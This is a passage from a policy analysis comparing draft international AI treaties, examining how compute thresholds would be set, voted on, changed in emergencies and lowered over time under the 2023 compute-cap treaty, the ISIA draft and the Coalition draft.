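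The proposal does not give the institutes a timetable or voting rule for doing this, or specify which findings would trigger a revision. If the British institute wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one wanted 10^26, the recommended provisions would offer no way to settle the disagreement. The paper cites domestic precedents for updating thresholds, but each gives the job to a single authority (the EU's AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce or, in the vetoed Californian bill, a state agency), and the network of institutes has no such authority.

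The proposal also does not name a scientific adviser. Elsewhere, the paper discusses two possible sources of shared advice, a scientific panel planned by the United Nations and further editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It also suggests that the institutes report every year on policy-relevant technical matters to inform the provisions of an agreement. None of this is formally connected to the threshold. A yearly report would also be slow by the standard of Heim and Koessler, who argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

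According to the paper, the treaty would need both the United States and China, but when it was written, China had no official AI Safety Institute. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. China would have to choose one of them or create a new institute before it could take part in setting the threshold.

The institutes would have one advantage over the technical bodies in the 2025 drafts. They could study the most powerful models directly, because this treaty allows training above its threshold. Auditors from the institutes or other public bodies would have access to a model's inner workings and test it during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Developers might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptably low.

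These audits would not show when the threshold had become too high. The institutes would need to know what models just below it could do, and the treaty does not require audits of those models. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, which could reveal the size of a training run but not what the resulting model could do. The 2025 drafts handle this better because they require supervision starting at a hundredth of the compute at which their ban begins. If the treaty required developers to submit models for testing starting at, say, a tenth of the audit threshold, the institutes would get similar evidence.

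Sharing the evidence would be difficult too. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, because the tests require security clearances and deep access to the model. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. An American institute, for example, might be unable to repeat a Chinese test used to justify a lower threshold.

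## Who decides, and by what vote

A proposed limit becomes binding only when some group of states accepts it or declines to stop it. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists the basic choices in designing such a group: the size of the membership, equal or weighted votes, the share of votes needed (a majority, a larger majority or everyone) and special rights such as permanent seats. The review is informal and much of its material came from conversations with language models, but the list fits the three treaty texts well. The ISIA draft has equal votes, a simple majority and some permanent seats, while the Coalition draft requires two governments to agree. The 2023 compute-cap treaty leaves almost all of these choices open.

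### A yearly conference with no voting rule

Under Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, the parties discuss the thresholds at their yearly conference in Geneva. The draft sets no quorum for the conference and does not specify what share of the parties must support a new threshold.

The missing voting rule hardly matters when the treaty has only two members, the number needed for it to enter into force, because both must agree to any change. But if there were forty members, and thirty voted to cut the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP while ten voted against, nobody could tell from the text whether the proposal had passed. The delegates could write their own rules of procedure, as conferences of states usually do, and might borrow the Vienna Convention's default for adopting a treaty's text at a conference. That default requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, or 27 votes out of 40. But the conference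 cannot bind a party that disagrees, so a lower limit would still need unanimity to apply to every party.

Article VI leaves the decision to a future agency, so negotiators would have to agree on seats and votes after the treaty was in force. By then, each government would have a good idea of which rule would favour it. A government content with 10^24 FLOP could also keep that limit by dragging out the talks, since the limit cannot change until the agency exists. The two 2025 drafts avoid both problems by writing the voting rule into the treaty.

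### Fifteen members and a simple majority

In the ISIA draft, an Executive Council of fifteen states decides on changes to the compute thresholds. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) always have seats. The Conference of the Parties elects the other ten for two-year terms, half of them each year, with a fair spread across regions. No member has a veto. The Security Council has the same make-up, but a resolution there needs nine votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it.

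When the Director-General proposes a new limit, the Council members first try to reach consensus. If they have not reached it after 24 hours, they vote. Each member has one vote, at least ten must take part (a two-thirds quorum), and the change passes if a majority of those "present and voting" accept it. A tie counts as a rejection. Diplomats normally treat a member that abstains as not voting, so each abstention can reduce the number of votes a change needs.

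| Members present | Abstentions | Votes needed to adopt a change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

If only ten states attend, six can set a worldwide limit, or four if another four abstain. The ten elected members make a quorum by themselves, so if all five permanent members walked out, six of the elected members could still lower the limit for everyone, including the two countries where most frontier AI development takes place.

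A slightly larger group could stop a vote by staying away. Six members who opposed a cut would lose by nine votes to six if they attended, but if they stayed away, only nine members would be present and the Council could not vote. Replacing the quorum with a requirement of eight votes, a majority of the whole Council, would remove this incentive.

Article XIV of If Anyone Builds It requires "a majority vote from the Executive Council" for technical changes, which may mean a majority of all fifteen members. On that reading, a vote of six to four would fail. Article III contains the more detailed rule and probably prevails, but the four governments that lost the vote could argue that Article XIV blocks the change.

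The 24-hour limit is very short. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its Executive Council 90 days to consider a technical change. No clause requires the ISIA's Director-General to circulate a proposal beforehand, so a delegate might have a single day to get instructions from home based on a summary of test results. Such haste gains little when progress is gradual. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a month of consultation would weaken the compute threshold by only about 9%. The Director-General has a separate power to act at once on sudden advances.

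The Council also appoints and dismisses the Director-General, who makes the proposals. Either decision takes two-thirds of the votes, or ten if all fifteen members take part. A majority of eight could approve a lower limit, but it could not dismiss a Director-General who refused to propose one. The two-thirds requirement protects the technical staff from a narrow majority that wants more lenient limits, but it also protects a Director-General who is too timid to propose stricter ones.

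### Two governments that must agree

The Coalition draft's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI says they may remain the only ones. The Council's "proactive" decisions, those it initiates itself, need consensus. Each member can also veto any decision of the technical body.

The drafters reached this design in steps. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a treaty with an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As an alternative, he mentioned the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no third body to carry them out. Scher and colleagues later said the talk covered an earlier version of their agreement. The ISIA draft, with its majority vote, appeared online with the book that September. By November, the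 Coalition draft had kept the technical body but moved the decisions much closer to the American–Soviet model.

One reason for the change is the power of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and that it must accommodate the strategic interests of each. Neither would readily join a council that could outvote the two of them together. Another reason is trust. The draft centralises only the functions that it must, and lets each country check the other with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues present this as a way to give each government the assurance it needs with as little loss of autonomy as possible.

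Consensus makes the agreement harder to weaken under short-term pressure. Careful review is meant to protect against overzealous officials who might impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

Their last reason, speed, supports a small council but not a consensus rule. They argue that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. With only two members, however, consensus and majority voting are equivalent, since one vote out of two is not a majority. The rules differ only when the Council grows. If each member independently had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a given cut, a council of two would pass 81% of cuts under consensus, a council of five 59% and a council of fifteen 21%. Under majority voting, a council of fifteen would pass nearly all of them. Real governments would not object independently, but each added member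 with a veto makes a cut less likely.

Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may add other states with great power or special leverage over AI development, and leave the choice to negotiation. Any existing member could block an addition, because enlarging the Council requires consensus whether it counts as a Council decision or an amendment. If the Council grows, the drafters would have to choose between the flexibility they want and a veto for every member. A majority rule for later members, with vetoes only for the first two, would preserve most of both.

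### Whether silence adopts a change

The Coalition draft does not make clear whether the Council must approve an ordinary change of threshold or can only veto it. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions through the Director-General. Under Article IV, it "may modify" the training thresholds by the process in Article III, and under Article XIV, it "may change" specific definitions, subject to the Council's veto. A proposal needs someone else's approval, whereas a change subject to veto stands until someone objects, so the outcomes differ when a government does not respond.

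| Response of the United States and China | If silence adopts the change | If silence blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Adopted | Adopted |
| One approves, the other is silent | Adopted | Blocked |
| Both are silent | Adopted | Blocked |
| Either vetoes | Blocked | Blocked |

Governments would stay silent fairly often. A change of government can leave the relevant posts empty for months. A government might also accept a lower limit in private but not want to endorse it in public because its companies dislike it. If silence counts as consent, that government can let the change through without comment.

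Most of the text suggests that a change takes effect unless it is vetoed. The consensus rule covers only proactive decisions, and a veto responds to something the technical body has already done. In their notes on Article III, Scher and colleagues describe rapid decisions by the technical body that can be vetoed. MIRI's summary likewise describes the body updating the FLOP thresholds as needed.

The main evidence on the other side is the emergency power, under which the Director-General can change a threshold at once but needs the Council's approval after thirty days. This power makes sense only if an ordinary change has to wait for a vote or for the end of an objection period. Otherwise the Director-General could use the ordinary route to change a threshold at once, without needing approval.

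The draft sets no deadline for a veto, and adding one would reconcile the clauses. Suppose the technical body cuts the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP in March, neither government reacts and developers plan their work around the new figure. In September, a new administration in Washington vetoes the cut. The text can be read either way on whether the limit would return to 10^24 or the veto would come too late. One sentence would settle this, for example that an ordinary change takes effect thirty days after notice to the Council unless a member vetoes it first. Thirty days would be quick enough for gradual progress and would leave the emergency power for cases that cannot wait.

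### Vetoes on the number and vetoes on single runs

However a treaty treats silence, one government can block a cut. Scher and colleagues present consensus as a protection against relaxing the limits, but it makes them equally hard to tighten. Deadlock favors looser limits, because better training methods weaken a fixed limit every year without a vote. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years of deadlock a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what took 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. A government that wants a looser limit can veto every cut, or withhold its consent to gain leverage in a dispute over tariffs or chip exports.

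Deadlock could also affect the post of Director-General, through which proposals for new thresholds must go. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, so if the United States and China could not agree on a successor when a term ended, nobody would have clear authority to propose lowering a threshold. Dismissal also requires consensus, so a Director-General whom only one of the two governments opposed could stay until the term ended, but would need that government's support to be reappointed.

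Article IV provides a partial way around the deadlock, although it was probably not written for that purpose. Every training run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either may withhold approval or demand changes to the run, and the article does not limit their reasons. If China vetoed a cut from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, American inspectors could still refuse every run above 3 × 10^23 anywhere in the coalition, including China.

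The effective limit on declared runs is therefore the lowest of the official threshold, the largest run the United States will approve and the largest run China will approve. Either government can lower that limit alone, but raising it above the official threshold requires both. Under the ISIA draft, the agency itself reviews planned runs, and a government that lost a vote to lower the limit would have no inspectors of its own with the power to refuse a run.

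The inspectors' power does not extend to runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report or get approved. As methods improve, more of the dangerous capabilities would be achievable below that level. Inspecting those runs would require lowering the Monitored Threshold, which either government can veto. The inspectors' power gives the governments time to agree on the threshold but cannot replace that agreement.

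This power to refuse approval is also easy to abuse. An inspector could refuse a rival country's medical model for commercial reasons, and the other side could retaliate. If the quarrel continued, neither country would approve anything and all training above 10^22 FLOP would stop. The people who fear superintelligence most would find that failure tolerable, but governments that joined on the understanding that useful AI work could continue would have a reason to leave. The inspectors' workload would be heavy even without a quarrel, because a well-funded university laboratory could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Requiring inspectors to send the technical body a written reason for each refusal would at least make commercial refusals harder to disguise.

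### States bound by a number they did not vote on

Under the Coalition draft, most countries would have no vote on the limit. If a French university wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, France would have to report the run, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to sign for it in France. The French government could recommend an amendment to the Council, which would have to consider it but could reject it. The Council could also invite France to a debate and give it sensitive information for that purpose, but France could not vote. If France joined the Council, it would gain a veto over thresholds but would still have fewer rights than the United States and China. Article IV gives the right to approve runs to those two by name, and the technical body's duty to share everything it learns also names only them.

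Outside states have somewhat more influence over research restrictions. In MIRI's summary, representatives from every signatory staff the technical body's Research Controls division, which maintains the list of forbidden and monitored research. There is no similar arrangement for training thresholds.

Taiwan would be in a still weaker position. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but the drafters do not expect it to join as a party. They suggest it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then be bound by limits it could not even formally propose to change, because only parties may submit recommendations.

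States outside the Council have more rights under the ISIA draft.

| Right of a state outside the Council | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who decides | Votes for ten of the fifteen Council members | None |
| Overall policy and budget | One vote in the yearly Conference | None |
| Changing the articles | May propose an amendment; a third of the parties must back its consideration | May recommend an amendment to the Council |
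| Three-yearly review conference | Takes part | Takes part by invitation |

The ISIA rights are indirect. If 193 states joined, as many as belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 188 without a permanent seat would compete for five Council seats a year. With no re-election, each would serve about once in 38 years. An elected member that supported an unpopular limit could lose its seat within two years, while the five permanent members never face an election. The Conference decides the agency's overall policy, so it might try to instruct the Council on how fast the limit should fall, but the draft does not settle whether the Council would have to obey.

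Defenders of such arrangements usually argue that a state consents to them when it joins, just as members of the United Nations accept binding decisions from a Security Council on which most of them have no seat. That defence is weaker if a state cannot easily withdraw its consent. Both 2025 drafts require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, to transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control or make them unusable. A government unhappy with a new threshold would therefore have to give up its AI industry to escape it. Scher and colleagues want to deter departure because one country that left to race ahead might lead others to follow. The 2023 treaty requires only six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

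The United States and China also need the other parties. Each party has to enforce the limit on its own territory, and a government with no say in the number has less reason to enforce it vigorously. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, an American–Chinese halt would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years. They expect nearly all states to join anyway because of the two countries' influence, helped by security benefits, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions, but they concede that militarily and economically strong countries will join only if it suits their own interests. Giving the other parties a collective right to block a change, say by a two-thirds vote within thirty days, would make the limit easier for them to accept. It would also add another way for a necessary cut to fail under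 the Coalition draft, so the right might apply only to proposals to raise the limit.

### Review conferences

All three texts also provide for periodic conferences to review how the treaty is working, at least once a year in the 2023 treaty and every three years in both 2025 drafts. The Coalition drafters chose three years over the five-year cycle of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may need to be even shorter.

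At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 between conferences held a year apart and by a factor of 27 between conferences held three years apart. The three-year interval does not slow threshold changes, however, because the councils in the 2025 drafts can act at any time. The yearly interval in the 2023 treaty matters far more, because until an agency exists the parties have no other regular meeting at which to change a limit.

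The Coalition draft guarantees states outside its Council only one occasion to discuss the thresholds with the two governments that set them, which is the review conference. The Council convenes the conference and must invite every party, but the draft gives the conference no power to adopt anything and no right to the test results behind a disputed threshold. Holding the conference every year, and sending out a summary of those results in advance, would let the other parties object while the threshold was still recent.

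## Emergency changes that take effect at once

Both 2025 drafts let the Director-General, who heads the technical body, put a time-sensitive change to a limit into force immediately, before any government has agreed to it, if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The clause in Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* is almost word for word the same as the one in the Coalition draft, but the two councils vote by different rules, so an emergency change is much more likely to be approved under one draft than the other.

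### What the Director-General may change

The power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring (at first, anything above 16 H100s) and the boundaries of restricted research. The FLOP thresholds include the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold, so the Director-General could extend supervision to smaller training runs as well as lower the threshold for the ban. The clause does not mention the Coalition draft's AI Technique Whitelist, so removing a method from it that turned out to be dangerous would have to go through the ordinary procedure.

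The Director-General alone judges whether delay is risky. Neither draft requires test results or written reasons, and neither limits the size of the change, so the Director-General could immediately lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. By contrast, a state that sabotages or attacks an illegal AI project under Article XII must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. A similar statement for emergency changes would take little time to write and would give the Council a written basis for judging them.

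The emergency power works best on research. Suppose a researcher accidentally finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, and reports it to the national agency that Article IX requires. If the work was not already banned, the Director-General could ban it that day, which would make it illegal to publish or teach. Without this power, the researcher could post the method online while the Council was deliberating, and a later vote could not undo the release.

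Thirty days is much too short for an emergency change to the cluster size. Scher and colleagues think this limit might have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100s. When the agreement starts, states get 120 days to find their clusters and move them into monitored facilities, and each planned transfer of chips needs two weeks' notice. An emergency cut would therefore probably lapse before most states had found the newly covered chips, and owners who had complied promptly could then take theirs back.

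### What thirty days amounts to

Applied to thirty days, or 0.082 of a year, the formula for the equivalent limit gives these figures.

| Progress in training methods | Equivalent limit after thirty days (FLOP) | Compute that would have matched a 10^24 run at the start (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain of 3 a year | 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.09 × 10^24 |
| Steady gain of 16 a year | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^24 |
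| One sudden gain of 7.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

The figure of 16 is a hypothetical extreme, more than five times the historical gain. Even at that rate, a month's delay would let developers get only 26% more out of the permitted compute, and lowering the limit by about 20% would offset this. An ordinary vote can deal with that. A jump the size of the transformer's, shown in the last row, is different because a month's delay would let developers legally train models that used to need seven times the permitted compute.

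So the emergency power matters for sudden advances. In the ISIA draft it saves little voting time, because the Council can vote on any proposal after 24 hours. It saves more time by letting the Director-General cut the limit before the advance is measured. A council would want to know the size of the advance first, and two supervised runs of 10^22 FLOP, one with the old method and one with the new, would take sixteen H100s about fifteen days. Scher and colleagues similarly describe the agreement's quick changes as rapid but "subject to slower review".

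### Whether the change survives

After thirty days, an emergency change under the ISIA draft needs a majority of the members voting, with at least ten of the fifteen present. The Coalition draft requires approval from both the United States and China. The table compares the results under each draft when these two governments vote the same way. Only the ISIA draft includes the other thirteen members.

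| United States and China | Other thirteen members | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for, one against | 8 for, 5 against | Change stays | Change lapses |
| Both against | 9 for, 4 against | Change stays | Change lapses |
| Both for | 4 for, 9 against | Change lapses | Change stays |
| Both for | 7 for, 6 absent | Change lapses (no quorum) | Change stays |

In the second row, nine states keep a limit in force against the wishes of the United States and China, which would still have to enforce it on their own companies. Fewer changes would stay in force under the Coalition draft, but both governments would support each one that did.

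As the last row shows, six members can bring back the old limit by boycotting the vote on an emergency cut, even if the other nine all want the new one. Boycotting a vote on an ordinary cut only keeps the existing limit in place. Keeping the emergency cut in force until the Council meets with a quorum would remove opponents' incentive to boycott, but supporters could then stay away to prolong the cut.

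The Coalition draft appears to set a stricter test for emergency changes than for ordinary ones. An emergency change lapses if both governments stay silent, while an ordinary change survives, on the likelier reading of the ordinary procedure. A careful Director-General would therefore order the emergency change and propose the same figure through the ordinary procedure on the same day, so that the new limit would outlast the emergency order if neither government objected.

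It is also unclear whether a single government could end the order early. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but the emergency clause mentions vetoes only for the period after thirty days. MIRI describes these changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which could support either reading.

### How secure the Director-General's job is

A Director-General who can act against the wishes of governments needs some protection from them, but neither 2025 draft lists permitted grounds for recall. The Council could therefore dismiss the Director-General for making an emergency change it disliked.

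A council would often lack the votes for a recall, which takes two-thirds of the ISIA's Council or both governments in the Coalition's. If the ISIA's Council rejected an emergency cut by eight votes to seven, the limit would go back up but the Director-General would stay in office.

Reappointment needs the same votes, so six ISIA members, or one of the Coalition's two governments, can deny a second four-year term to a Director-General they could not have dismissed. If an American company made a breakthrough in the last year of a Director-General's first term, an emergency cut might be the right response, but the Director-General could be denied a second term for making it. A single, non-renewable term of about six years would remove that pressure, although the Council might be stuck with a poor choice for longer.

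Both drafts give the emergency power only to the Director-General, so nobody could use it while the post is vacant. Under the two-thirds rule, six ISIA members could keep the post vacant by rejecting every candidate. Appointing a deputy with the same power at the same time as the Director-General would let the deputy act during a vacancy.

### Pausing runs without changing the limit

Article IV of both drafts separately lets the technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, without changing the threshold. It can do this if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause lasts until it judges that the runs can safely continue. For example, it could pause a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that showed unexpected hacking ability, even though the run was well below the ban threshold.

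| | Emergency change | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Director-General | Technical body |
| Reason | Inaction poses a security risk | Monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour |
| What it affects | FLOP thresholds, cluster size, research boundaries | Supervised runs, from 10^22 FLOP up to the ban |
| How long it lasts | Thirty days without approval | Until the body deems training safe |

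The power to make emergency changes overlaps with the power to pause training runs, perhaps more than the drafters intended. The drafts don't define a class of runs, so the technical body might be able to pause every run above 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This would affect declared training in the same way as lowering the ban to that figure, except that the pause would have no expiry date. A Director-General might be tempted to replace an emergency change with a pause when the change was about to lapse. The main obstacle is that a pause must be based on monitoring findings. A research paper describing a more efficient method could justify an emergency change, but staff could order a pause only after seeing worrying results in a supervised run.

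Under the Coalition draft, either government could veto a pause. The Chinese and American inspectors sign their approval before a run begins, and no clause lets them withdraw it later. If the United States vetoed a pause on an American run, Article IV would give China no clear way to stop that run.

Under the ISIA draft, no single state can veto a pause. The Council could presumably overrule a pause by majority under its general power of oversight, though *If Anyone Builds It* provides for appeals only against slow reviews of planned runs. States can make these appeals to the Director-General or the Council. The agency can extend the reviews as often as it likes, so it could also hold back runs that have not started.

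The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies mainly on pauses, which the network of AI Safety Institutes could order, according to the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out*. Because the institutes could stop a dangerous project above the threshold, an outdated threshold would do less harm than it would in a treaty that relies on a ban.

### Emergency plans in the 2023 treaty

Article IV of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves emergency response to each state. Every party must develop at least one plan showing that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, for example by stopping a training run just before or just after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. A plan may also cover stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by cutting off other software's access to it. States must test their plans regularly.

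The 2025 drafts could borrow from this. Their articles don't require such drills, although Scher and colleagues list scenario-based incident response among the measures governments could adopt now. The drafts' pause power also applies only to training, so the technical body can't use it to quickly withdraw a model already in use.

The 2023 plans cannot change the threshold, and no other article gives anyone an emergency power to do so. If a breakthrough came a week after the yearly conference, the parties might not discuss the threshold for another fifty-one weeks unless they called an extra meeting. A government could still use its plan to halt a domestic training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that a new method had made dangerous, because Article II bans "highly dangerous" systems whatever their compute.

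Article VIII also sets up a hotline between national leaders. Since the treaty lets any state regulate below the thresholds, a group of leaders could agree over the phone to lower their national limits the same day. That might be faster than any procedure in the later drafts, but it would bind only the leaders who agreed.

### Overzealous officials and expired limits

The thirty-day limit exists partly because an overzealous official might misuse this much power. Scher and colleagues concede that some parts of the agreement "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", and they suggest safeguards including narrow authority, control by several governments and transparency. The emergency clause is narrow in subject and time, and governments take control after a month, but it does poorly on transparency because the Director-General does not have to explain anything.

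A single false alarm would do fairly little harm. Developers might lose up to thirty days on training runs that fall between the new limit and the old one, but they could resume from any checkpoints they had saved. Companies could keep running their existing models. Repeated false alarms would do more harm, since governments might start rejecting every emergency change or leave the agreement.

The harm from a lapse depends on how well the parties have kept the limit up to date. If an advance the size of the transformer came soon after the treaty took effect, a restored limit of 10^24 FLOP would still not allow models comparable to the largest of 2025. But if the limit had stayed at 10^24 through two years of ordinary progress, the same advance would allow the equivalent of 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 that GPT-4 was the first to exceed. At the realistic chip speed that Scher and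 colleagues assume, about 390 H100s (some $12 million at 2025 prices) could finish a run at the restored limit in another thirty days, and anyone with access could then copy the result.

This is a good reason to make it harder for emergency changes to lapse. One option is to reverse the default, so that an emergency change stays in force until the Council votes to end it. Under the ISIA draft, ending a change would take eight votes if all fifteen members voted, which seems reasonable. Under the Coalition draft, both governments would have to agree, so either one could indefinitely keep a threshold cut that mainly hurt its rival's companies. Neither government would be likely to accept that risk.

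As a compromise, the Coalition draft could let either government extend an emergency change once, by sixty days. The full ninety days would give staff time to measure the advance properly, and would match the time the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its Executive Council to consider a technical change. A government could still abuse the extension to hold back a rival, but for sixty days at most.

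## Lowering the limit over time, by promise or by schedule

Under every procedure described so far, a limit changes only when somebody decides to change it, while training methods keep improving. Drafters who want the limit to keep up can word this more or less firmly. They can predict that the limit will need to fall, which obliges nobody. They can require governments to lower it, so that refusing would breach the treaty. Or they can schedule cuts in advance, by date or by formula, so that the limit falls unless the parties vote to stop it. No article in the three treaty texts lowers a limit without a new decision.

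### What the wording commits anyone to

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) predicts in its summary of Article III that the criteria for both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" as algorithms improve. The article itself requires only a review. It describes both thresholds as proxies "that will be updated over time" but does not mention lowering them.

The rest of the treaty counts against reading that last phrase as a commitment, though it sounds like one. Elsewhere, a clause that imposes a duty names who owes it, usually with the words "Each State Party undertakes". The phrase about updating names nobody, and it comes in a sentence that only recognises the thresholds as imperfect. If delegates at the first review agreed that a given capability now took a third of the compute but left the limit at 10^24 FLOP, every state would still have kept its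 promises.

The starting figure is also not tied to a date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 is equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods of November 2023, when the treaty appeared. To ban the same level of capability as in 2023, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. But if states ratified the 2023 text today, the ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, and the first review would come a year later.

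Article VI leaves adjusting the thresholds to a future agency. In a companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil propose giving this job to the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would be a secure laboratory and the only place where AI above the Moratorium Threshold could be developed. They write that MAGIC "will need to update these thresholds over time", and they would let it decide how. The quoted statement is still a prediction. The consortium would have little reason to resist a cut, since a lower limit binds everyone else. It might be tempted to cut too far, because each cut would give it a monopoly over more of the field.

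*Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for thresholds "with a procedure to lower these over time". This request specifies the direction of change, which the articles of the 2023 treaty do not. Either a yearly vote or a formula would satisfy it.

Both 2025 drafts allow the technical body to change the thresholds but do not require it to. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the Coalition draft's numbers, says the thresholds "can be modified as needed".

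| Text | Words about changing the limit | What they amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, summary | "will need to be lowered over time" | A prediction |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Articles III and X | The parties "review" the limit and "discuss possible changes" | A duty to meet, and none to lower |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Article VI | A future agency "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds | A task for a body that does not exist yet |
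| *Taking control* | MAGIC "will need to update these thresholds" | A prediction, with a body responsible |
| *Urging an International AI Treaty* | "a procedure to lower these over time" | A request for a procedure |
| ISIA draft | The Secretariat may modify the thresholds | A power |
| Coalition draft | The technical body "may modify" the thresholds | A power |

One sentence could turn the 2023 prediction into a duty, for example by requiring the parties to lower both thresholds at each yearly review at least in proportion to the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. This would improve the treaty, but parties that disagreed about the size of the fall might adopt no figure at all. They would then all be in breach, the limit would still be 10^24, and the treaty would leave them to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

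### How long each gap lasts

*A Narrow Path*, TAISC, the PauseAI proposal and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* use higher thresholds than the treaty texts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. It attributes to both Miotti and Aguirre a ban at 10^27 FLOP and regulation from 10^25. Miotti's figures appear to come from *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan he wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The ban threshold is 1,000 times the one in his 2023 treaty, and the regulation threshold is 10,000 times higher than it was there.

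How quickly a fixed pair of limits goes out of date depends on the ratio between them. The next table shows how long it takes before a developer at the lower limit can match a run at the original ban, if nobody revises either limit. It uses the usual estimate of 3 for g, the yearly gain from better methods. MIRI reports that more recent data point to a much faster trend but gives no figure, so the table also uses 6.

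| Proposal | Lower limit (FLOP) | Ban (FLOP) | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| ISIA and Coalition drafts | 10^22 | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| TAISC | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Under TAISC, only the joint laboratory may exceed the lower limit. After about five years at the historical rate, a company outside the laboratory could legally build what the treaty at first forbade even the laboratory to build.

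Higher limits don't last any longer in this sense, but they leave more room for cuts. A ban that started at 10^27 could fall threefold every year for 6.3 years before it reached 10^24. It would also be easier to police while the limit was falling. MIRI points out that 100,000 chips and a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 FLOP run. But much more capable systems would be legal from the start, and MIRI's reason for starting low is that nobody knows how much compute is too much.

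PauseAI's scheme partly avoids the problem. One of its criteria, alongside 10^25 FLOP and the number of parameters, is whether a model is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. If meeting that criterion is enough to bring a model under regulation, the rule tightens without a vote, because it covers any such model however little compute the model takes to train. The 2023 treaty's separate ban on human-level AI likewise applies regardless of compute. But to apply PauseAI's criterion, someone has to predict a model's capabilities before training. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI itself concedes that this is hard and that the criterion may be hard to enforce.

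How much a limit weakens each year also depends on which computation it counts. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, a model's training compute includes data preparation, fine-tuning and every other computation that contributed to it. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, the compute behind that model's output counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. Suppose a developer halves the final run by first using 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a second model that writes better training examples. Counting only the final run would make the developer appear twice as efficient, but the total under the appendix's definition would hardly change. A broader count therefore slows the yearly weakening, although inspectors would have to trace the history of every data set to apply it.

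### The arithmetic of cuts and reviews

To hold capability constant for three years from a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP, the parties would have to cut the limit to 3.7 × 10^22 if training efficiency triples each year, or to 4.6 × 10^21 if it grows sixfold each year. The second figure is below 10^22, where the Coalition draft's supervision begins, so a developer could illegally exceed the limit by a factor of two without having to report the run. A schedule for lowering the ban's limit therefore has to lower the oversight threshold as well.

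Three years of the same cuts would lower the oversight threshold from 10^22 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^20 at a gain of 3, or to 4.6 × 10^19 at a gain of 6. Sixteen H100s reach the first figure in six and a half hours and the second in 49 minutes. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross the threshold by accident, but after these cuts many of them would, which would bring them into the system.

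Both 2025 drafts also limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP. If only the main limit fell threefold a year, it would reach the post-training limit after 2.1 years, and from then on the rules would allow more compute for improving an old model than for training a new one. Many older models with public weights took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so improving one of them would be the obvious way around the schedule.

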